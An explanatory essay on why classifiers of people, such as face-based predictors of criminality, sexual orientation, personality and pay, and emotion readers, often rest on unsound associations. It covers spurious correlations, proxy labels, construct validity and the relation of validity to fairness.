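# How classifiers of people turn unsound assumptions into harmful predictions

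## What it means for a classifier to rest on an unsound association

A classifier is a program that assigns people or things to categories. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, courts to rate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and employers to screen candidates. In a learned classifier, a computer fits the sorting rule to past examples instead of a person writing it by hand, and an organisation then applies the rule to new people.

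An unsound association is any link between the input and the recorded answer that does not justify the prediction someone makes from it. A classifier can rely on such a link and still score very well on the tests developers usually run.

### Training and testing

Each training example has an input and a label. The input is the kind of data the program will receive in use, such as a photograph, a form or a voice recording, turned into numbers. The label is the recorded answer for that example, such as "repaid" or "did not repay".

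*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the Perceptron, an early classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read an image of 20 by 20 points through 400 light sensors, multiplied each reading by a weight and added up the results. If the total was positive, the machine put the image in one class; otherwise, it put the image in the other. Whenever the chosen class differed from the image's label, the machine adjusted its weights. Today's networks have far more weights and arrange them in layers, but training still means changing the weights so that the output matches the labels more closely.

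This procedure doesn't determine how the program gets from input to label. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one the training finds. The standard example is a program meant to tell cows from camels. Photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the colour of the ground therefore fits them nearly as well as a rule based on the animals, but it fails on a cow in the desert.

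A program could also do well in training by memorising the examples. Developers guard against this with a held-out test, in which they train the program on some of the examples and then compare its answers on the rest with the labels. But both portions come from the same collection. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022), in *The worst of both worlds*, list trust in this split as one source of overconfidence in machine learning, because the result carries over only if the cases encountered in use resemble those in the collection. An external test checks that assumption on data that someone collected elsewhere, later or by other means.

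Two figures usually summarise a classifier's test results. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the labels. AUC ("area under the curve") applies to classifiers that produce a score, before anyone has chosen the score above which a person is flagged. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hardt and Recht advise scepticism about AUC. In their example, two classifiers have the same AUC, but when false alarms are held below 10%, one catches up to 80% of the true cases and the other only 50%.

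Someone who acts on a flag also needs to know the classifier's precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait. Suppose 10 people in 100 have it, and a classifier is right about 90% of those who do and 90% of those who don't. It flags nine people correctly and nine wrongly, so its precision is 50% even though its accuracy is 90%.

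### The blue wall

In an invented example, a firm has photographs of 200 employees, 100 labelled "reliable" and 100 labelled "unreliable". A blue wall appears behind 90 of the employees labelled reliable and 10 of those labelled unreliable. The difference arose because the photographer worked through two lists on two days, and someone else had booked the blue room on the second day.

A program trained on these pictures may well learn the rule "blue wall means reliable". That rule correctly classifies 90 of the reliable staff and 90 of the unreliable, so it is right for 180 out of 200, or 90%. If the firm holds back 40 photographs at random, the rule will score about 90% on those as well, since they come from the same two sessions. The AUC is also 0.90. If one reliable and one unreliable employee are picked at random, only the reliable one has the blue wall 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The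 two backgrounds match another 18% of the time, and these ties count half, which gives 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

Suppose an applicant sends a snapshot taken in her kitchen. The rule marks her unreliable, as it does everyone without a blue wall behind them. If the firm photographs all applicants in the blue room, the rule will mark them all reliable. Either way, the employer learns nothing about any applicant's reliability. A thousand more photographs from the same two sessions would not help, because they would only make the 90% figure more precise.

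A spurious correlation is a link that holds in the training data but not where the classifier is used, because nothing stable produces it. When a trained model relies on such a link, it is called a shortcut. Researchers also speak of "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early 20th century. As Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Hans was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. He could not answer when the questioner's face was hidden, which was in effect an external test.

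Statisticians use "spurious" more broadly, for any correlation that is not causal, but that definition is too broad for judging classifiers. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both and neither causes the other, but a model could predict the tide quite well from the brightness of the night. Of the 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations that they examined, only 12 used a causal definition, while 126 focused on whether the correlation generalises to new data. A sound predictor also doesn't have to be a direct cause. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) mentions race as a risk factor for death from COVID-19, and the two may be linked partly through access to health care. Whether an association is sound depends on whether some reason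 for it will still operate where people use the classifier.

Even a stable association can be the wrong one to use, depending on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical program that sorts water birds from land birds. If only the pictures of water birds carry a photographer's signature, the association between the signature and the type of bird comes from how the data was collected. But in any representative sample, water appears behind water birds more often than behind land birds. A program should rely on that association to classify the habitat, but not to classify the bird.

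### What the label stands for

Even if the blue room had been free on both days, the firm would still have a problem, because a personnel file doesn't record whether someone is reliable. Reliability is a construct, a quality one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. The file contains proxies, which are recorded measures that stand in for the construct, such as days absent or a manager's rating.

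*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this vocabulary from the social sciences to machine learning. One of its examples is teacher effectiveness, which many American school districts have estimated with models based on changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, received 6 out of 100 from such a model one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

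Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Jacobs and Wallach write that it is "always a matter of degree" and that makers should argue for it with several kinds of evidence. One part of it, discriminant validity, requires that the score not measure something else. The blue-wall score fails this requirement because it tracks the room perfectly.

Testing a classifier on held-out data cannot show whether the association it rests on is sound. The test compares predictions with labels, and if the training labels don't capture what they are supposed to represent, the held-out labels have the same flaw.

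An association between input and label can be unsound in five ways:

1. The trait does not show in the input, which is the trouble with physiognomy, the practice of inferring character from the face or body.
2. The label measures something else, as when a health programme records what patients cost and treats the figure as what they need.
3. The label records an opinion or a stereotype, so that a program trained on raters' impressions of honest faces reproduces the raters' impressions.
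4. The link is an accident of data collection, like the blue wall, or like metal markers that different hospitals place differently on chest X-rays.
5. The link is real but wrong for the decision, as when families did well because a child-welfare office stepped in, and a program trained on those outcomes advises leaving similar families alone.

The child-welfare case, from Coston and colleagues, is the easiest of the five to miss because the data may be accurate and the pattern real. The office wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, but its records show what happened after it acted.

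One classifier can have several of these faults, and the remedies differ. Retaking the photographs against a plain background would stop a classifier from relying on the blue wall, but it would not help if faces do not show the trait being predicted. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, argue that a program trained on labelled examples always predicts the labeller's judgement. This is right for labels like "trustworthy", but it seems too strong for a label like a missed loan payment, which records an event, even though somebody had to decide what counts as missed.

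### Contested and refuted assumptions

Every classifier of people rests on some assumption that a sceptic could question, so it matters how weak that assumption is. Some of these assumptions have been refuted. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, describe tasks that an extensive literature has debunked, where the data have no plausible connection to what is being predicted. Their leading example is inferring criminality from a person's appearance. Better data or a larger network will not make such systems work. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems that can never do what their makers claim.

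A high test score does not show that an association is sound, either. Andrews and colleagues grant that the face-reading studies they criticise found robust patterns, some of which held up on examples kept back from training. But they argue that data about the world always contain regularities, many of them put there by whoever collected and labelled the data. Finding a robust pattern, such as the blue wall, is therefore not evidence for any particular explanation of it.

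Other assumptions are contested, meaning that informed people know the evidence and still disagree. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, predicts whether a child will be removed from home. People disagree about whether removal is a fair proxy for harm, and neither side's point refutes the other's. The tool's developers argued that it is fair, and they had evidence, since children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with injuries. Coston and colleagues note that the records show removals only for families whom the office chose to investigate.

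Other tasks fail because developers lack the necessary data. Raji and colleagues include much predictive policing among these, because complete and accurate records of when and where crimes occur do not exist. They add that a developer with better records can sometimes do a task that another developer can't, but no developer can do one that rests on a refuted association.

The builder of a system that rests on a contested assumption should tell users what the assumption is and what evidence supports it, but should stop work on the system if the assumption has been refuted. Vendors have a motive to describe a refuted assumption as contested, and they can easily find a single dissenting study to cite. Such a study should count only if it bears on the assumption itself, so another accuracy figure is not enough.

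### Validity and group fairness

Much public criticism of classifiers concerns unequal error rates, where a classifier wrongly flags members of one group more often than members of another. That fault is serious, but it is different from resting on an unsound association.

If the 200 photographs show 100 women and 100 men, with the labels and the blue wall divided evenly between them, the rule wrongly rejects 5 of the 50 reliable people in each group and wrongly passes 5 of the 50 unreliable people. The rule is therefore fair by any comparison of error rates, even though it is worthless. It would also satisfy the four-fifths rule, an American hiring guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. Raji and colleagues observe that audits of hiring tools concentrate on this ratio and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the prediction.

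Conversely, a measure can capture the right attribute but have errors that differ between groups. Height on a dating profile is still a measure of height, but Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites which found that men overstate their height more often, and by more, than women do.

The two faults often occur together because a bad proxy's errors tend to follow a pattern. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of a firm that measures employees' quality by their past salary. The score then measures pay instead of quality, and it carries existing pay gaps by sex and race into every later decision based on it.

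The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, shows how far people can argue about fairness without considering validity. An investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Both findings can be true, because when two groups have different base rates, no imperfect score can have equal error rates and also mean the same probability of reoffending in each group. One has to choose, and Jacobs and Wallach rightly call this a choice between values. But COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, and people can be arrested for crimes they didn't commit, while many crimes lead to no arrest. Both definitions of fairness therefore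 compare predictions with arrests rather than with actual reoffending. Coston and colleagues conclude that validity has to come before fairness, since nobody can judge whether errors fall equally without knowing what would count as an error.

### The order of the work

The same reasoning gives the order in which to build or examine a classifier. The first step is to consider the trait and whether the input carries any information about it. The second is to establish what the label records. Next comes training, where the classifier can learn a coincidence in the data as a rule, and then testing on data from outside the original collection. After that, an organisation has to turn the score into a decision about a person, and someone has to be able to withdraw the system if it fails. Careful work at a late step does not repair a fault from an early one. For example, even the most thorough test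 of the blue-wall rule against the firm's own labels could not show that those labels record reliability.

Withdrawal comes last in this order, but the team can choose at any point not to proceed. Coston and colleagues criticise the usual checklists because teams use them to confirm that every step is complete before release, which assumes that the model will be released. They would have the team ask whether a model is appropriate in that setting at all.

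## Deciding whether character can be read from a face

Faces make a good test case for the first step, which is to ask whether the input carries any information about the trait. Photographs are easy to get, since most professionals have one online, and they do show some facts about a person. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, accept that programs can estimate age, body mass index and certain health conditions from a face with reasonable accuracy. Age, for instance, leaves lines on the skin. Nobody has established a comparable sign for honesty or a tendency to crime, but companies sell predictions of these traits anyway. Andrews and colleagues mention one tool marketed to defence contractors, whose makers say it can predict "terrorism", "pedophilia" and "bingo playing".

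### From Lavater to Lombroso

Physiognomy goes back at least to ancient Mesopotamia. In the 18th century the Swiss writer Johann Kaspar Lavater taught that beauty reveals moral character: "In proportion as he is morally good, he is handsome." A century later the Italian Cesare Lombroso proposed a "born criminal type" that an examiner could recognise from facial structure. Lombroso believed that inherited flaws showed in anatomy as well as in behaviour, and he made facial measurement a popular way to look for them. Bowyer and colleagues recount that critics eventually discredited the work because it lacked valid control groups. Without a properly chosen comparison group of law-abiding people, nobody could tell whether the supposed marks of a criminal were more common among criminals.

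Andrews and colleagues describe how people used physiognomy, eugenics and phrenology (the reading of character from the skull) to justify slavery, the seizure of colonised peoples' land, forced sterilisation and genocide. American legislators adopted a model law by Harry Laughlin that barred people with "undesirable" characteristics from having children, and Nazi Germany imitated it, sterilising over 400,000 people against their will. This history doesn't settle the factual question of whether a face carries information about character, but it explains why critics were alarmed when computer scientists took the question up again.

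### Criminality

The best-known modern attempt is by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang (2016), who later answered their critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no beards or scars. Of these, 730 showed "criminals". Police notices of wanted suspects provided 330 of them, and a city police department provided the other 400 under a confidentiality agreement. A program collected the remaining 1,126 photographs, of "non-criminals", from the web. The paper describes the "criminals" as convicted, although a wanted suspect has not yet had a trial.

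Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face and upper neck, converted them to greyscale and evened out the brightness. The best of their four classifiers, a neural network, matched the label 89.51% of the time. Labelling every man "non-criminal" would have been right for 1,126 of the 1,856 men, or 60.7%. The network's accuracy was almost 29 percentage points higher, so it was certainly detecting some difference between the two groups' pictures.

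Bowyer and colleagues point out that all the criminals' pictures came from the police and all the others from the web. Any consistent difference between the two kinds of picture would therefore separate the groups perfectly, just as a blue wall would if it appeared behind every reliable employee and no unreliable one.

Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such explanations. In one test they assigned the labels at random and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only a real difference between the two groups of faces could explain the original result. The test does show that the network hadn't just memorised 1,856 pictures. But shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the source of the photograph and the face, so accuracy would have fallen whichever the network was using.

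They also added random noise to mask any traces that particular cameras leave in an image, and the network's accuracy dropped from 89.51% to 76.88%. Their strongest evidence is that simpler classifiers, which received only the positions of points such as the eye corners, mouth corners and nose tip, still scored between 79% and 84%. Those positions don't depend much on the camera, but they do depend on expression. The angle between the nose tip and the two corners of the mouth was on average 19.6% smaller in the criminals' pictures, and a slight smile would widen that angle.

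Critics suggested that the system was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in typical faces from the non-criminal group, only somewhat more relaxed expressions. They also said that most of the non-criminals' pictures were taken by organisations such as estate agencies and law firms for their own websites, while the criminals' pictures were ordinary government identity photographs. This does little to help their case, since a man has more reason to look relaxed on his firm's website than in a government identity photograph.

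In the same reply, they admitted that they could not control for the men's social and economic status, and that accuracy would probably drop if they did. They called it a "serious oversight" to have treated a court conviction as the truth. They also opposed any practical use of the method, partly because they calculated that only about 4% of the men it flagged would be offenders.

Bowyer and colleagues did not have access to Wu and Zhang's network, so they based their objection on the study's design, but they did show how easily such a design misleads. They took 1,721 police mugshots from an American government collection and 1,721 ordinary photographs from a research collection of web images, and trained a simple classifier on 60% of them. It classified 95.86% of the rest correctly. They then ran it on 689 portraits from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a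 criminal record, and it labelled 63% of them criminal.

Hashemi and Hall had published a similar study in the *Journal of Big Data* in 2020, naming Lombroso as an inspiration and reporting 97% accuracy. Their 5,000 criminal faces were printed mugshots digitised with a single model of camera. The 5,000 other faces came from five research collections of photographs taken of live people with various cameras. Hashemi and Hall noticed the difference but thought it might have contributed only slightly to the accuracy. One of them later told Bowyer and colleagues that the two had agreed with the journal to retract the paper. Even perfect accuracy would have been weak evidence that faces reveal criminality, because American police take mugshots at arrest, before anyone has established guilt.

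Studies of human judges have had the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Cornell University study in which people seemed able to pick out criminals, but the researchers had mixed mugshots with photographs of students on campus. A later Cornell study took all its pictures from one source, and the judges' accuracy was low, though still above chance.

### Sexual orientation

A 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski is harder to dismiss. As Andrews and colleagues describe it, the study collected photographs and stated sexual orientations from online profiles, used a neural network to turn each face into a set of numbers, and fitted a simpler model to predict orientation from those numbers. From a single image, the AUC was 81% for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges. An AUC of 81% means that when the classifier scored a randomly chosen gay man and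 a randomly chosen straight man, it ranked the gay man as more likely to be gay 81% of the time. That is much easier than correctly classifying 81 of every 100 men in a crowd, though Andrews and colleagues, like much of the commentary, call these figures accuracy.

To explain the result, Wang and Kosinski trained a second network to tell men from women and used its estimate of how likely a face was to be female as a measure of femininity. On this measure, gay men's faces were more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces were more masculine than straight women's. They presented this as strong support for the theory that unusual exposure to sex hormones before birth affects both facial features and sexual orientation.

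That conclusion requires the signal to come from facial anatomy, but a profile picture also shows much else. Wang and Kosinski noted that glasses, facial hair and make-up can be signs of orientation. A network that tells men from women may also use make-up, in which case a high femininity score may not mean a feminine facial structure. Wang and Kosinski also found that the outline of the face alone predicted men's orientation with an AUC of 75%, but the outline of a face in a photograph depends on the camera angle as well as anatomy. In *A Replication Study*, John Leuner (2019) raises the possibility that classifiers using the whole image and those using only the shape of the face were both learning from the angle.

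Leuner repeated the work with an independent set of photographs, and the models could again predict sexual orientation, so the original result wasn't specific to one set. But a replication on similar photographs can't show whether the models rely on anatomy or grooming, because two groups that groom or pose differently in one set of profile pictures will probably do so in the next.

Critics also asked why anyone would publish such a tool. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) quotes Wang and Kosinski's defence that the work was a warning. They wrote that the results revealed a danger to gay people's privacy and safety, and that suppressing the results could leave people unable to protect themselves and lawmakers unable to act. Leuner kept the source of his photographs secret because of the same danger.

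The defence has some force, because a hostile government could misuse a classifier that works from grooming as easily as one that works from bone structure. But the warning is incomplete without an explanation of the result. A person in danger can change their picture if the classifier relies on beards, glasses and camera angles, but this would do little good if it relies on fixed features, as Wang and Kosinski claimed.

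### Personality

Personality should be an easier case, because a well-established measure exists. Psychologists commonly describe people by the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and measure them with questionnaires. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through advertisements on social networks. They asked for photographs with neutral expressions and no make-up. After screening, they had 31,367 photographs of 12,447 people who had completed the questionnaire. They trained neural networks on 90% of the data and tested them on the other 1,245 people. The paper's listed affiliations include two companies, AIPictor and BestFitMe.

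The correlation between the scores predicted from faces and the self-reported questionnaire scores ranged from 0.14, for openness in women, to 0.36, for conscientiousness in men. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Variance measures how much people's scores differ, and the square of the correlation gives the share of it that the prediction accounts for. The predicted scores therefore account for about 2% (0.14²) to 13% (0.36²) of the variance in the questionnaire scores.

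An employer who knows nothing about the applicants might guess that each has average conscientiousness. The typical error (the root mean square error) is then one standard deviation. A predictor with correlation *r* can reduce this error to √(1 − *r*²) standard deviations at best, which is 0.93 for a correlation of 0.36 and 0.99 for one of 0.14. The photograph therefore reduces the employer's typical error by at most 7% for the best-predicted trait and 1% for the worst-predicted.

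Kachur and colleagues translate their average correlation into a 58% chance that their network correctly picks which of two random people scores higher on a trait, compared with 50% for random guessing. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, so it ranges from about 54% for the weakest trait to 62% for the strongest. They concede that the method can hardly replace a questionnaire, but write that it does better than the average stranger who meets the person face to face.

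Even this modest signal may not come from the face. Kachur and colleagues write that they cannot separate facial features in their data from make-up, camera angle, slight expressions and the other choices people make about their pictures. A careful person, for example, may upload a carefully taken photograph. It is sensible to conclude, as they nearly do, that they measured how personality shows in a self-chosen picture.

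Studies of facial shape under controlled conditions better isolate what the face itself contributes. In a 2017 study that Kachur and colleagues cite, S. Hu and colleagues used detailed three-dimensional scans and found correlations with the five traits of 0.11 to 0.21 for men and −0.06 to 0.11 for women. Kachur and colleagues did much better for women with ordinary photographs, as one would expect if the choice of photograph matters, but they also had far more training data.

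The ratio of a face's width to its height has attracted even more attention. Researchers have linked it to aggression, deception, dominance and the drive to achieve. But Kachur and colleagues describe the findings on facial cues and personality as inconsistent and hardly replicable. They cite a 2017 paper by Kosinski, who is not a sceptic about reading faces, which reported that the ratio does not predict how people describe their own behaviour.

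Discriminant validity is also a problem, since a score for one trait shouldn't measure something else. Men who called themselves agreeable in the questionnaires also tended to call themselves open, with a correlation of 0.20. In the network's predictions for the same men, the correlation was −0.32. Several other pairs of traits were more strongly correlated in the predictions than in the answers. Kachur and colleagues suggest that a general personality factor with a biological basis might explain this, but they acknowledge that consistent differences in picture quality could too.

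### Faces and pay

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) applied an updated version of the same algorithm to the LinkedIn photographs of about 96,000 people with MBAs from American business schools. They report that the resulting scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", predict the rank of a person's business school, pay, job changes and career advancement. They also find that people tend to enter occupations that value their apparent traits, and earn more when they do.

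The detailed figures here come from the March 2025 draft of the study, which covers 70,593 men and 26,316 women who graduated between 2000 and 2023. The study uses estimates of their pay, which a data firm, Revelio Labs, made from details such as job title, employer, location and seniority. The graduates did not take a personality test, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* mentions, so their face scores have never been compared with their personalities.

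Guenzel and colleagues ranked people by how "desirable" their five scores were, then compared the top and bottom fifths by estimated pay in their first job after the degree. The table shows how the pay gap changed as the researchers held more factors constant.

| Held constant | Gap for men | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Also attractiveness and features of the photograph | 4.6% | 8.6% |
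| Also age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Also business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Also occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

With everything but occupation held constant, the remaining pay gap is larger than the gap between Black and white men in the sample (3.5%) and about two thirds of the gap between Black and white women (7.3%). The face scores were only weakly related to grades and admission tests at several leading schools, so they aren't a proxy for academic ability. But most of the variation in people's careers remains unexplained. The five scores alone account for 0.1% of the variance in business-school rank among men and 1.2% among women.

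"Desirable" means whichever mix of the five scores went with higher pay in these same data, so the top fifth was bound to earn more. In a large sample this exaggerates the pay gap only a little, but in a small one it can produce a gap by chance alone. Among 217 women from the leading schools, the gap was 15.5% even though none of the five traits had a statistically significant relation to pay.

Guenzel and colleagues offer three reasons why a face might reveal personality. Genes influence both, and so do hormones before and after birth. People also treat a person according to their face, and the person adapts, as when adults with babyish faces become more agreeable because others expect it of them. Each of these is possible, but none shows that a score computed from a photograph measures personality. Genetic differences account for an estimated 30% to 60% of the variation in the Big Five,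 for example, but this helps predict personality from a face only if some of the same genes also shape the face enough to show in a photograph. Guenzel and colleagues leave the precise mechanism to other researchers.

A face score could easily predict pay without measuring personality. Recruiters, managers and clients see the same face that the algorithm analyses. If they favour people who look healthy, well-off or confident, any score that reflects those qualities will predict pay, even if it is labelled a personality score. The table partly supports this explanation. For men, holding attractiveness and features of the photograph constant cut the gap by more than half. The analysis could adjust only for measured qualities, such as blur, glasses and smiling, which did not include the cost of a haircut or the skill of a photographer.

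The face scores also correlate with one another differently from questionnaire scores. Among the men who answered Kachur and colleagues' questionnaires, agreeable people tended to be more conscientious (a correlation of 0.41) and more extraverted (0.32). Among the male MBA graduates in the 2025 draft, the correlations between the face scores for the same traits were −0.30 and −0.40. A reversal this large makes it doubtful that "agreeableness" means the same thing in both studies, even allowing for the differences between Russian volunteers and American managers and for changes to the algorithm.

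Guenzel and colleagues have two replies to such doubts. The first is that the scores are fairly stable. They compared LinkedIn pictures of 273 people with pictures from their business-school directories, taken eight years earlier on average, and the scores agreed quite well, so they don't depend only on the lighting on a particular day. But this stability doesn't show that the scores measure personality, because a person's bone structure and looks are stable too.

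Their second reply is stronger. In earlier questionnaire research, conscientious people did better in education and extraverted people did worse, and the face scores are related to business-school rank in the same way. A score unrelated to personality would match that pattern only by chance. But the match is partial. The face score for agreeableness is associated with a better school for men and a worse one for women, and the score for conscientiousness is associated with faster pay growth for men and slower growth for women.

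### Prediction without a known mechanism

Each of these studies reports a score that beats chance, but none has a confirmed explanation for it. Andrews and colleagues argue that this gap is fatal. In their view, every inference depends on theory, so a researcher who trains a network to find criminals in photographs has already assumed that criminality is a lasting quality of a person and that it is visible in the face. Because the assumption is unstated, nobody tests it, and a high score then seems to confirm it. Wu and Zhang reasoned this way when they wrote that a low score would refute the idea that character can be read from faces, and then took their high score to establish it.

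The objection is old. The Greek physician Galen complained that physiognomists reported what they had seen, such as hairy chests on hot-tempered men, but never gave the cause. In the 18th century Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, answering Lavater, argued that astronomers could predict an eclipse years ahead while nobody could forecast the weather two days ahead because the weather is far more complicated. He added that a human life is more complicated still. He also mocked physiognomists for not explaining how faces could reveal character, asking whether a man would become malicious if someone pressed his nose flat.

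The opposing argument is that a rule may be useful before anyone knows why it works. Marginal Revolution's *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on an economics blog, is an example of this attitude. Its author was impressed by the study of MBA graduates but cheerfully admitted being unable to say in simple terms what the five traits are. Guenzel and colleagues similarly argue that employers already rely on the rank of an applicant's school, although it explains little of the variation in careers, because few other facts predict any better. Science also offers respectable precedents, such as Newton's law of gravitation, which predicted the motion of the planets very well even though Newton could not explain what gravity was.

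Predictive success can support a theory when rival theories predict different results. Andrews and colleagues are right about the studies they criticise, but their principle is too strong if it means that predictive success can never support a theory. Bowyer and colleagues suggest two experiments on criminality in which the rival theories would predict different results. One would use photographs of identical twins of whom only one has a criminal record. The other would use pairs of similar-looking people, one with a record and one without, cropped from the same group photograph so that camera, lighting and occasion were the same. A classifier's success on such pairs would be hard to explain away, unlike Wu and Zhang's 89.51%, which the source of the pictures would have produced just as well.

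People can use a rule without a complete explanation of why it works, as defenders of unexplained rules say, but they need to know enough to tell whether it will keep working and whether it serves their purpose. Newton's law met that standard because astronomers could keep checking it against new observations, and publishing a prediction doesn't affect a planet's orbit. Job applicants, however, react to how they are screened. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that a photograph may be harder to manipulate than a questionnaire, but they also expect that people would edit their pictures, or even have surgery, if employers began to screen faces.

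An employer screening applicants by their faces needs to know why the score predicts pay, even if the employer cares only about results. The employer wants people who will do the job well, but the score in the study of MBA graduates predicts what other employers pay. It might help if it detects conscientious people, but if it works because recruiters overpay for a certain look, an employer who adopts it will overpay too. Both explanations produce the same pay gap, so the employer can't judge from the gap alone whether the tool is useful. Guenzel and colleagues say explicitly that they are not advocating such screening, which they describe as statistical discrimination in its most basic form.

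### Questions to ask before going further

A team that is considering a classifier of faces can settle a good deal before it collects any data.

- **When would the trait begin to show?** Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one person: before any thought of crime, after planning one, after committing it, in prison, and after release. Someone has to label each picture "criminal" or "non-criminal", and every choice implies a belief about what changes a face. The law adds a further difficulty, since a marijuana user may be a criminal in one American state and not in the next. If no labelling makes sense, the project should end here.
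- **Did the pictures for every label come from the same source?** Bowyer and colleagues would have journals reject any study in which each label has a source of its own. A buyer can apply the same rule to a vendor.
- **Has anyone compared the score with the trait itself, in people like those it will judge?** A link with pay or promotion is no substitute, because other people's reactions to a face can produce it.
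- **Could one simply ask?** Kachur and colleagues trained their networks to imitate a 75-item questionnaire. They recommend the imitation where speed matters more than accuracy, which is a poor description of a decision about someone's job.
- **What could a person do to change the result?** If a new photograph is enough, the system is judging photographs. If nothing is enough, a person who has worked to become more reliable gets no credit for it. Guenzel raises this worry in Knowledge at Wharton: real personal growth may go unrewarded because it doesn't show on the face.

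## Deciding whether emotion, lying or aptitude can be read from video and voice

Unlike a still photograph, a video shows the face moving and usually includes the voice, and feelings do affect both. Vendors often present a program's analysis of a video as a single finding, such as that an applicant is enthusiastic and will sell well. That finding combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the program detected a movement, such as a smile; that the smile came from a particular feeling; and that the feeling predicts what the person will do.

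### Detecting a movement

Computers detect facial movements fairly well. Psychologists describe these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible muscle action (12 is raising the lip corners) without assuming what it means. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs agree with trained human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 contest that used less controlled pictures, agreement was below 83%. Programs have probably improved since then, but even a perfect one would establish only which movements a face made, such as a smile, and not what the person felt.

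### From a scowl to anger

The review by Barrett and colleagues was a turning point for the second claim because it separated the question of how often angry people scowl from the question of how often a scowl means something other than anger. Earlier work had often confused the two.

Duran and Fernández-Dols pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants and found that people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and in 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019) quoted Barrett's figure that people scowl about 25% of the time when angry. A later essay, *Darwin Was Wrong*, puts it at about 35% in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. By any of these figures, a program that looks for scowls will miss most anger.

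Nobody has a good estimate of how often a scowl means anger, because most studies did not report how often people scowled when they weren't angry. The answer depends heavily on that rate. Suppose someone is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those. If they also scowl in 1% of the other 900 moments, that adds 9 scowls, and 25 out of 34 scowls (74%) mean anger. If they scowl in 10% of the other moments, perhaps because they concentrate a lot, that adds 90 scowls, and only 25 out of 115 (22%) mean anger.

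Smiles are also an unreliable guide to happiness. Of 55 judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 produced a Duchenne smile, the kind that wrinkles the corners of the eyes and that many psychologists took as a sign of real happiness. All 8 were interacting with other people at the time.

Results also vary across cultures. When researchers asked students in countries including Gabon, Canada, China and India to pose an angry, frightened or surprised face, the poses were fairly similar. But people's faces match these poses much less well when they feel the emotion, so the similarity may show only that the students share beliefs about what these emotions look like. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fear as a threat or as anger. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies move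 their faces during real emotional episodes.

Posed faces are poor training data for the same reason. In *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025), Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo argue that psychologists, by relying on posed faces, have confused how people respond to an expression with how well they can tell what someone feels. Even skilled posers don't follow the stereotypes closely. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency.

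### The case for reading emotion

Defenders of the older view accept that expressions vary, but they attribute the variation to other processes, such as people hiding their anger at work. They could add that the low figures may partly reflect poor measures of feeling. No objective test identifies anger, so researchers have to rely on what people report or assume that an insult made them angry. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps a program detect hidden anger from the face alone.

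The defenders' best evidence comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a study of reactions to 2,185 evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers could use viewers' facial movements to predict, "with remarkable accuracy", the average feeling each video produced, but individuals varied a great deal. The movements had largely the same meaning across these cultures, though many Japanese expressions were subtler.

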